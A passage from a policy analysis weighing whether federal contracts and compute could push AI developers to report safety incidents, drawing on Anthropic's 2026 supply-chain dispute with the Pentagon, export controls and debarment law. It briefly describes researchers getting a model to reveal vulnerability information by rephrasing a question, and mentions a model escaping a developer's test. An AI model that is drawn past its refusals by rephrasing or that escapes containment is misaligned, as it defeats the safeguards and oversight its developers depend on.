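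A federal contract can weaken the duty to report under SB 53. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract for a classified system barred the developer from telling outsiders about the system's failures, the developer could argue that it did not have to report them to California. New York's act has no such exception.

California also missed a chance to tie government-supplied computing power to incident reporting. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for research, if the legislature funds it. The act does not require developers to have reported their incidents to use the cluster.

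Another part of SB 53 could eventually produce something like the Clery Act's pair of penalties. It allows California to let developers meet the state reporting duty by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. Suppose a federal contracting regulation required reports of the same incidents and California accepted it as equivalent. A developer that chose to report under it and hid an incident could then lose its contract and owe the state up to $1 million. The current GSA clause would not qualify, because it does not require reports of critical safety incidents.

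## How much do AI developers depend on federal money and compute?

Large AI developers depend on federal money far less than most colleges do. Anthropic expected public-sector customers to bring in more than $500 million a year in 2026, about 0.7 percent of what it was earning by the third quarter. Developers seem to depend even less on federal compute, because they rent most of their computing power from private companies. SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026, depends more on federal money. US agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, though apparently mostly for rockets and satellites.

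### Anthropic's public-sector revenue

The $500 million figure comes from a declaration that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, filed in court in March 2026. Anthropic was suing over a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts on security grounds. The company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to the Reuters account in The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Annual recurring revenue is what current contracts and subscriptions would bring in if they continued for a year, so it can differ from the revenue a company records. The figure may also include state and local customers, in which case the federal part is smaller.

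Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's total revenue was $17.0 billion for the three months to September 30. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and $500 million would be about 0.7 percent of it.

But the two figures are about six months apart, and Anthropic grew very quickly in between. Around the time of the designation, Alabama Daily News put the company's projected 2026 revenue at $14 billion, which would have made the public-sector share about 3.6 percent. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, more than double that projection.

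Public-sector sales may have grown too. Ramasamy said their annual rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. If they had kept pace with the rest of the business after that, they would have reached about $2.4 billion a year by the third quarter, and the share would still be 3.6 percent. That seems unlikely, because President Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, although a court blocked the order a month later. The share is probably closer to 0.7 percent, and it is small on either estimate.

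Anthropic's best-known federal deal is smaller still. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That $200 million equaled about 13 days of Anthropic's revenue at the time, but little more than one day's revenue a year later. A penalty based on losing a contract of fixed value therefore becomes weaker as the developer grows.

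Anthropic has many other large customers. About 250 each brought in more than $10 million in the twelve months to September, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Direct sales understate what Anthropic could lose, because an exclusion can also drive away contractors and private customers. Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, several times its expected public-sector revenue. The company also projected that its public-sector business would reach billions of dollars within five years. A developer that hopes for similar growth might care more about staying eligible for federal contracts than its current sales suggest.

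### Other developers

The Pentagon made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI in mid-2025, each worth up to $200 million. The amounts paid can be much lower. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed only about $2 million.

Most of these companies do not publish their federal revenue, so the table uses whatever gives the best indication of it.

| Company | Total revenue | Known federal or public-sector revenue | Share of total |
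|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion a year, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | More than $500 million a year expected in 2026 | About 0.7% |
| OpenAI | More than $20 billion a year, at the rate it reached in 2025 | Total unpublished; defense agreement worth up to $200 million | At most 1% from the defense agreement |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $403 billion in 2025 | Total unpublished; defense AI agreement worth up to $200 million | At most 0.05% from the defense AI agreement |
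| Microsoft | About $282 billion in the year to June 2025 | Total unpublished, but probably billions of dollars | Under 10% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $18.7 billion in 2025 | About $3.9 billion | 20.9% |

Microsoft states in its annual report that no single customer provided more than 10 percent of its revenue, which sets an upper limit on the federal government's share. AI is only part of what the government buys from Microsoft and Google; it also buys a great deal of ordinary software and cloud computing. Excluding either company from all federal contracts would therefore cost it much more than ending an AI agreement would. It would also leave agencies without the email, document and data storage services that their staff use every day.

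The same problem is clearer at SpaceX. Federal agencies provided 25.2 percent of its revenue in 2023, 24.2 percent in 2024 and 20.9 percent in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). These figures include the past results of xAI and the social network X, and the federal share would probably be higher without them, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

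SpaceX appears to have more to lose from an eligibility penalty than any other developer in the table. But in 2025 it launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main launch program, and all five US crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. If xAI's staff hid an incident, officials could hardly exclude the whole company without grounding much of the space program. They could exclude just the AI business, but then most of the company's federal money would not be at risk.

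SpaceX is also becoming less dependent on the government as it rents out more computing power. Its revenue reached $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $7.56 billion from its AI segment, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). If agencies were still paying it at the 2025 rate, their share of its revenue would have fallen below 7 percent. In the second quarter, a single buyer, apparently rival AI developer Anthropic, provided 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That buyer may now matter about as much to SpaceX as the whole federal government did a year earlier.

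### Subscriptions for a dollar

Many federal employees got their AI tools through deals that brought the developers almost no revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT through GSA's OneGov program for $1 a year per agency. Anthropic made a similar offer, Google and xAI charged between 42 and 47 cents, and Microsoft gave away its Copilot assistant for a year, according to the South Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*.

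A developer that lost one of these deals would have lost a dollar a year from each agency. It would also have lost the chance to get federal employees used to its product before raising the price, which was presumably why it charged so little.

OpenAI's $1 offer ended on September 30, 2026. Agencies now pay half the usual price for what they use, with no minimum spend, under an agreement that runs to the end of 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Google's offer was due to expire on the same day, and GSA had not announced a renewal by September 10.

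The new terms give OpenAI more federal revenue to lose, but they are still generous. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* says that the company is waiving a license fee that is normally $15 per user per month, and that more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. At the normal price, a million licenses would cost $180 million a year before usage charges.

The discount also weakens the threat of losing federal business. When computing power is scarce, a developer that loses a half-price customer can sell the same capacity to someone else, possibly at full price, and its profits might even rise. A college that loses its federal aid, by contrast, can't easily fill the empty places with students who pay for themselves.

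An agency that excluded a developer would have to find another supplier and retrain its staff. Agencies do have a choice of suppliers. In early 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating terms of use with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI at the same time, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). But excluding several developers at once would be much harder than excluding one, and several had incidents in their own tests in 2026.

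### What computing power the government supplies

Federal compute comes in three main forms, and only the offer of land is aimed at companies that build large commercial data centers.

| What the government offers | Main users | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Department of Energy supercomputers | Scientists at universities, national laboratories and companies | Free to winners of a competition if they publish their results; users who keep their results private pay the full cost |
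| National AI Research Resource pilot | US researchers and teachers, mostly at universities | Free to successful applicants |
| Department of Energy land for data centers | Companies that build and run data centers | The company leases the land and pays for construction and power |

The Department of Energy's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers. A large AI developer could apply to use them for published scientific research, but it would get no subsidy for training a secret commercial model and would have to share the machines with climate scientists and physicists. The department has also begun to rely on private money for new machines. In a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD, announced in October 2025, companies supply the equipment and capital, the department hosts the computers, and both sides share the computing power.

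The National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024 for researchers who cannot afford the computing power that large companies have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft take part as donors. Microsoft, for instance, promised $20 million in cloud computing credits. The government therefore could not punish these companies by cutting off their access, and the resource could suffer if they withdrew their contributions.

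The resource is also small compared with what a large developer spends on computing. The task force that designed it asked Congress in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent almost twice that on short-term computing alone in the third quarter of 2026.

Federal land could eventually matter more. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The sites already have some energy infrastructure, and the department hoped to speed up permits for new power plants there. No large developer seems to depend on one of these sites yet.

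The government can attach conditions to leases of federal land. An order that President Biden signed in January 2025 would have required security measures at AI data centers on that land, including protection for model weights. President Trump revoked it that July, but a later administration could require incident reporting in leases in the same way.

A developer that built a data center on federal land could not move it, so it would depend on the government far more than it did before signing the lease. Its lawyers and lenders would therefore want strong protection against eviction before billions of dollars went into the site, and would probably resist any lease that an agency could end over one missing report. They might more readily accept a narrower condition, such as a bar on expanding the site until the developer had filed its reports.

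### How much computing power developers buy privately

By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. About $121.3 billion is for Google's cloud. Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Each monthly payment is more than twice what Anthropic expected to earn from the public sector in a year.

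Developers with this much private capacity have little use for a federal grant of supercomputer time, but they can still run short of computing power. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter mainly to two costs. One was $5.0 billion of computing power bought on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. Nolan also reported that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It could therefore pay for more capacity, but it could not get it cheaply at short notice.

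The government would therefore have the most leverage if it controlled a large amount of electricity or computing capacity that a developer needed immediately. The Gulf oil leases gave it that kind of leverage over BP, but AI developers have more alternatives, since they can build on private land or in another country. A federal site would give the government comparable leverage only while those alternatives were slow or expensive, and they could become faster or cheaper before a dispute over a missing report was settled.

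### How colleges compare

The federal government provided an estimated $120.8 billion in Title IV aid to students at about 5,400 institutions in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. That averages about $22 million per institution. Anthropic's private computing commitments alone equal more than seven years of this aid.

The average covers large differences between colleges, such as Woodland Community College and Liberty University. Liberty's students received more aid in 2017 than Anthropic expected from the whole public sector in 2026. But Anthropic took in $500 million in less than three days during the third quarter, so it could replace its public-sector revenue far more easily than Liberty could have replaced its students' aid.

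Some colleges get almost all their revenue from federal aid. Congress had to limit this share for for-profit colleges, which lose their eligibility if more than 90 percent of their revenue comes from federal education funds for two years in a row. Public community colleges depend less on federal aid because they also receive state and local money. A few colleges, such as Hillsdale College in Michigan, refuse federal student aid.

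A college can also lose more than the federal share of its revenue. A student may pay part of the tuition with a federal grant or loan and the rest from savings. If the college loses its eligibility for federal aid and the student leaves, it loses both payments. An AI developer that loses a federal contract can keep its other customers, unless they take the exclusion as a warning. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

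### Who depends more on the government?

Some AI companies and laboratories depend on federal money about as heavily as many colleges do. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military, earned about 55 percent of its 2024 revenue from governments, mainly the US government. University laboratories rely on federal grants, which pay for a little over half of university research in the US, and they are the main users of free federal computing time. The threat of exclusion would be serious for either group. But these companies and laboratories rarely train models large enough to fall under the state reporting laws, so they would seldom have an incident they had to report.

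An eligibility penalty would be more useful against smaller developers. A company with $20 million in revenue, including $5 million from a federal contract, would lose a quarter of its revenue if an agency excluded it. The state laws would not fine a company this small for hiding an incident, so the penalty would fill a gap, but it would also do the most harm to the companies least able to survive it.

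Federal agencies could also put pressure on the large developers indirectly, through cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and the Pentagon got Anthropic's models through cloud partners' platforms. An agency could require a cloud company to offer only models whose developers had agreed to report incidents. A developer that refused would lose its federal sales through that company, but those sales are already part of the small amount it earns from the government.

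The threat would be much greater if the government made cloud companies stop supplying computing power to a developer that hid an incident. But the cloud companies would have a strong reason to resist. The amount Anthropic has committed to spend on Google's cloud is more than 13 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract that Google shares with three competitors.

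## What happened when the government stopped buying from Anthropic?

The government fell out with Anthropic in 2026 over contract terms, not over a failure to report an incident. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives warned in March that this could cost the company billions of dollars that year, but its revenue kept growing quickly, and there is no sign that it has dropped either restriction.

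Anthropic could afford to lose the government's own purchases. The much bigger danger was that contractors, suppliers and private customers would feel they had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused a day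 before the deadline.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gives a separate reason for each of the two restrictions. The company said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that using them that way would endanger American soldiers and civilians. It considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It supported all other lawful national security uses and said that, to its knowledge, the restrictions had not affected any government mission.

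Officials objected to a supplier putting its own limits on lawful military operations. A White House spokesperson accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the military operates, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth later argued in court that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

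Some officials were also angry that Amodei had defended the restrictions in a public blog post. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, they believed he was appealing to engineers at rival companies and feared this would make other AI developers harder to deal with. They may therefore have wanted to make an example of Anthropic as well as replace it.

On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and give it six months to hand over its services to another provider. He also wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Hours later, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on a classified network.

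### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. It was much narrower than his post. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. A defense contractor could therefore keep using Claude for its other work.

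The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to do so.

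By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other developers' models, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). The move suggests that even a large agency can replace most of a developer's services within a few months, so a threat to exclude a developer may be more believable than critics of debarment would expect. But the Pentagon also said it would stop relying on a single AI provider, and if it divides its work among several developers, each will have less of that work to lose.

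Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. It won in one court and lost in the other.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | District court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the government's actions |
| April 8 | Appeals court in Washington | Refuses to pause the Pentagon's designation |
| August 27 | District court in San Francisco | Strikes down the designation and the orders against the company as illegal retaliation |
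| September 25 | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, by two votes to one |

The district court's temporary order settled little in practice. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). The appeals court let the Pentagon continue to exclude Anthropic while it considered the case. Its judges described what Anthropic faced as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

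Officials also disagreed with one another. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic." A day later Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. As of December, civilian agencies appear free to buy Claude, while the Pentagon can still exclude it. The government said in August that it would appeal the San Francisco ruling. Even if that ruling survives, agencies don't have to buy Claude, and some may prefer to stay with the suppliers they chose in the meantime.

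### What executives predicted in March

Three Anthropic executives described the likely losses in court filings, which The Standard summarized. Their estimates overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Business at risk | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue lost immediately, and hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk |
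| All public-sector customers | More than $500 million in annual recurring revenue could shrink substantially or disappear |
| Defense contractors and others that depend on the department | Anthropic could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from them |
| The whole company | 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars" |

Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, gave the last estimate. He allowed for the chance that some customers would interpret the government's actions as broadly as possible and stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. He also warned that investors might lose confidence, which would make it more expensive to raise money.

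Private customers had already begun to react. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave these examples:

- A business partner switched from Claude to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which ended expected sales of more than $100 million.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million in total.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract.
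- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million because of the Pentagon dispute.

More than 100 business customers had also asked what might happen to them if they kept working with Anthropic.

These deals total about $300 million, roughly eight days of revenue at the company's February annual rate of $14 billion. Not all of that money was lost, since some customers had only delayed a decision. The executives were trying to persuade a court to act quickly, so they had good reason to emphasize the worst outcomes in their forecasts. The examples are better evidence because they describe what customers had already done.

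### Companies that build on Claude

The designation also created a risk for companies that had no part in the dispute. Figma, which makes design software, had used Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies. In May it warned investors that it might have trouble selling to the government if Anthropic remained designated a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). The danger would be greatest if agencies barred Claude and if Figma could not find a suitable replacement.

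Figma's position was a little like that of students at a college that loses its federal aid. If an agency excluded a developer for hiding an incident, companies like Figma would also be harmed, though they hid nothing. But they could switch to another model, which is usually easier than changing colleges, and the agency could give them time to do it.

Microsoft (2026) filed a brief backing Anthropic's request for an emergency order against the government, and several technology trade associations later supported Anthropic in the appeals court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also supported it in a personal capacity. Officials who want to exclude a large developer can expect opposition from its customers and perhaps its rivals. The opposition might be weaker if the developer had concealed a dangerous incident, because Anthropic's case also raised the question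 of whether the government could punish a company for its views.

### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by around the start of June, according to Particle News. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, nearly five times what three months at the February rate would have brought in. The company also raised $65 billion from investors in late spring at a valuation of about $965 billion, and by October it had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

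Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, to about 45 percent over three months. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, attributes this mainly to strong competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's models. He does not list the Pentagon dispute as a cause.

But the executives could still have been right despite the fast growth. They were comparing Anthropic's revenue with what it would have earned without the government's actions, which nobody can observe directly. In September, the company still maintained that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Federal Times reported. If it had lost $3 billion by the end of that month, its revenue for the first nine months of the year would have been $36.2 billion without the designation instead of $33.2 billion, a difference of about 8 percent. The company would have grown extremely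 fast in either case.

Anthropic was more cautious in its share prospectus. It told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned of significant harm to its reputation whatever the courts decided, and said customers might demand extra contractual protections, Nolan reported.

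Neither statement measures the loss well. A company has reason to stress the harm it is suing over and to list every possible risk in its prospectus. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn investors about changes in government policy. Better evidence would come from comparing Anthropic's sales to defense contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work, before and after February. Anthropic does not appear to have published those figures.

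The same exclusion could hurt another developer more. The district court blocked part of the ban within a month, so customers were not subject to all of it for long. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it could give a departing customer's share to someone else, which a developer with slow sales and idle computers could not do.

The cause of the dispute may even have helped Anthropic find new customers. Bloomberg reported "unprecedented demand" for Claude in the days after Hegseth's announcement, as consumers showed their support. A developer that lost its contracts for hiding a dangerous incident would be unlikely to get the same sympathy. We can't separate these influences with only one case.

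### Did the threat change what Anthropic did?

The threat did not work on Anthropic. The company knew before the deadline that it could lose its Pentagon business, and it still refused the new term. After Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic said that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

This is some evidence that the prospect of losing federal contracts can't force a large developer to do something it strongly opposes. It is weaker evidence about incident reporting, because the government wanted Anthropic to give up two public commitments that it considered matters of principle. Doing so would probably have upset some of its employees and customers. A developer would give up much less by sending an agency a short description of an incident, so a smaller threat might be enough.

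Anthropic also had to refuse openly, because the Pentagon was waiting for an answer. But a developer can keep quiet about an incident that outsiders haven't discovered and hope to keep its contracts. The 2026 dispute doesn't show how a developer would weigh that choice.

### Which loss could really hurt?

The loss of the Pentagon's own purchases was small. Anthropic expected to lose $150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately, which was about 1 percent of its annual revenue rate in February and about 0.2 percent by the third quarter.

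Most of the losses that executives feared would have come from private customers. If Rao's "multiple billions" meant only $2 billion, and Anthropic lost all $500 million of its expected public-sector business, the other $1.5 billion would have had to come from those customers. Some were defense contractors that might drop Claude to protect their own government work. Others, like the financial institutions in Smith's examples, seem to have worried mainly about being associated with a company the government had called a security risk.

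Anthropic's lawyer made much the same distinction in the appeals court. He argued that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, instead of damaging the company's reputation with a supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The greatest danger to Anthropic was losing its suppliers. Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic chips that Axios describes as vital to the company's survival. Hegseth's post, taken literally, would have required Nvidia to end those sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide cloud computing to the Pentagon, so they would have faced a similar choice between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Without chips or cloud computing, Anthropic could not have served its private customers.

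The formal designation left contractors free to deal with Anthropic outside their work for the Pentagon. By around the start of June, the company had secured much more computing power from Amazon and Google and was renting more from SpaceX, another military contractor. These suppliers evidently did not expect to lose their own contracts for working with Anthropic.

The government threatened a ban that could have crippled Anthropic, but the designation it eventually issued was much narrower. If agencies only stopped buying from a developer that failed to report, the loss would be closer to the one Anthropic could easily absorb. This penalty might still frighten some private customers, and how many would depend partly on the official reason for it. A bank may worry more about a developer that the government calls a national security risk than about one that filed a report late.

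### The export controls in June

Anthropic responded much more quickly when the government restricted what the company could sell. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models. The company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. It restored them on July 1, after the department lifted the restrictions.

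Roytburg recounts media reports that the order followed a discovery at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Amazon researchers found that Fable would reveal information about software vulnerabilities if they rephrased a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

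Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract term and challenged the designation in court, but it obeyed the export order immediately and sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against it. It responded differently partly because a company can legally turn down a contract but can't legally ignore an export restriction. The order also threatened its main business. Anthropic's revenue had recently reached an annual rate of $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If the two models brought in a tenth of that, their 19-day absence would have put about $245 million at risk, more than the maximum value of the two-year Pentagon agreement. The actual loss could have been smaller, because some customers probably used Anthropic's older models instead.

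The export order was more like California's suspension of Cruise's permits than like the loss of a contract, because the government's power did not depend on how much it bought from Anthropic. Such an order could also affect developers that have no federal business. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order.

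But the order was a response to a flaw that another company had found, not a penalty for hiding one. A developer that expects officials to take a model off the market whenever they learn of a flaw has a strong reason to hide flaws from them. Restrictions on sales could encourage honest reporting only if officials used them mainly against developers that had concealed an incident, and treated those that reported one more leniently.

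## Could agencies lawfully exclude a developer for not reporting?

Agencies could probably exclude a developer that broke the law by hiding an incident, provided they gave it notice and a chance to respond. Their case would be much weaker if no law or contract had required the report, as may have been true of the Hugging Face break-in. Congress could remove most of the doubt with a new statute. The Constitution gives companies little protection against losing federal business for breaking a clearly stated rule, but officials can't use the rule as a pretext to punish a company for its opinions.

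### Ordinary suspension and debarment

The usual rules for excluding contractors are in subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing. The government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025, but Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still cited the subpart's procedures in August 2026.

An official can debar a company that a court has convicted of or held liable for an offense such as fraud, bribery or making false statements. The official can also debar a company without a court judgment if it probably committed a serious breach of a federal contract, or did something else serious enough to cast doubt on its "present responsibility," meaning whether the government can trust it to deal honestly and do the work.

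Contractor suspension is quicker and requires less evidence.

| | Contractor suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Adequate evidence of misconduct, plus an immediate need to act | A conviction or civil judgment, or a preponderance of the evidence |
| Chance to respond | 30 days after notice, with the suspension already in effect | 30 days after notice of a proposed debarment, which already bars new contracts |
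| Usual length | Up to 12 months, or 18 at the Justice Department's request, unless legal proceedings begin | Up to three years |

Either one generally bars a company from new federal contracts, grants and loans, so it could cut a developer off from compute that an agency supplies through a grant. Agencies can let existing contracts continue, as they did with BP, and an agency head can waive the exclusion.

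Other contractors can't give an excluded company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 unless it is for commercial off-the-shelf items. If a standard chatbot counts as such an item, a cloud company could keep reselling a debarred developer's model to agencies.

The procurement specialist Jessica Tillipman pointed out that officials may exclude a company only to protect the government, not to punish it. Under the FAR, they consider whether the company disclosed the misconduct promptly, cooperated with investigators, disciplined the people responsible and improved its controls.

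### Would an unreported incident qualify?

An agency could most easily justify excluding a developer if their contract required the report, because willfully breaching a federal contract is a listed ground for debarment. But the current GSA clause covers few safety incidents.

If the incident was unrelated to a federal contract, the official would probably have to rely on the general ground of present responsibility. The EPA's suspension of BP shows that misconduct outside a contract can be enough, but BP had already agreed to plead guilty to crimes, including obstructing Congress. A developer that hid an incident from California would at most have broken a civil law, unless it also lied to investigators. A court judgment against the developer under SB 53 would make the agency's case much stronger, since the official would not have to prove the violation again.

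The case for exclusion is weakest when the developer had no duty to report. A California official said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. If OpenAI had kept quiet about it, a federal official seeking to exclude the company would have had to argue that it was untrustworthy for withholding information that the state's regulator did not think it had to provide.

Since 2008, the FAR has allowed officials to debar a contractor if one of its senior people knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence of certain federal crimes, a violation of the False Claims Act or a significant overpayment. This is close to the eligibility penalty that an AI reporting law would need, because the failure to disclose is itself a reason for exclusion. But the rule applies only to misconduct connected with a federal contract, so it would not cover a model that escapes from a commercial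 developer's private test. A new rule could add AI incidents to the list of required disclosures, although including incidents unconnected with any contract would be a bigger legal step.

An agency doesn't need any of this to stop buying from a developer. It can let a contract expire or choose another bidder, and before each award the contracting officer must decide whether the company has a satisfactory record of integrity. Lawfare argued that the government had ordinary ways to drop Anthropic as a vendor and needed no extraordinary powers. But officials can't use a series of separate refusals to impose an unofficial ban. Courts call this de facto debarment and can require the same notice and chance to respond as for a formal debarment.

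### The two supply-chain statutes

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two statutes rather than the debarment rules. Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier on security grounds with fewer safeguards than those rules. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, after a foreign intelligence service compromised military networks through malware on a USB drive. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

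| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The heads of the Pentagon and the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| What it covers | Technology for national security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required beforehand | 30 days to respond, unless an urgent security need justifies a delay |
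| Result in Anthropic's case | Unlawful (August 2026) | Upheld (September 2026) |

Under both statutes, the official must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A supplier excluded under section 4713 has 60 days after notice to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision. Section 3252 appears to bar court review if the government limits disclosure of its reasons, although Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar.

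Section 3252 also affects less of a company's business than debarment. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the district court that contractors could use Claude under a general license, even to write software for a military system. An agency that used this statute to punish a missing report would therefore put a very damaging label on the developer but exclude it from a fairly narrow range of work.

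### Why the district court ruled for Anthropic

In August, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. The government's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with the company. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government stopped relying on that argument.

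Other evidence suggested that security was not the real reason. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

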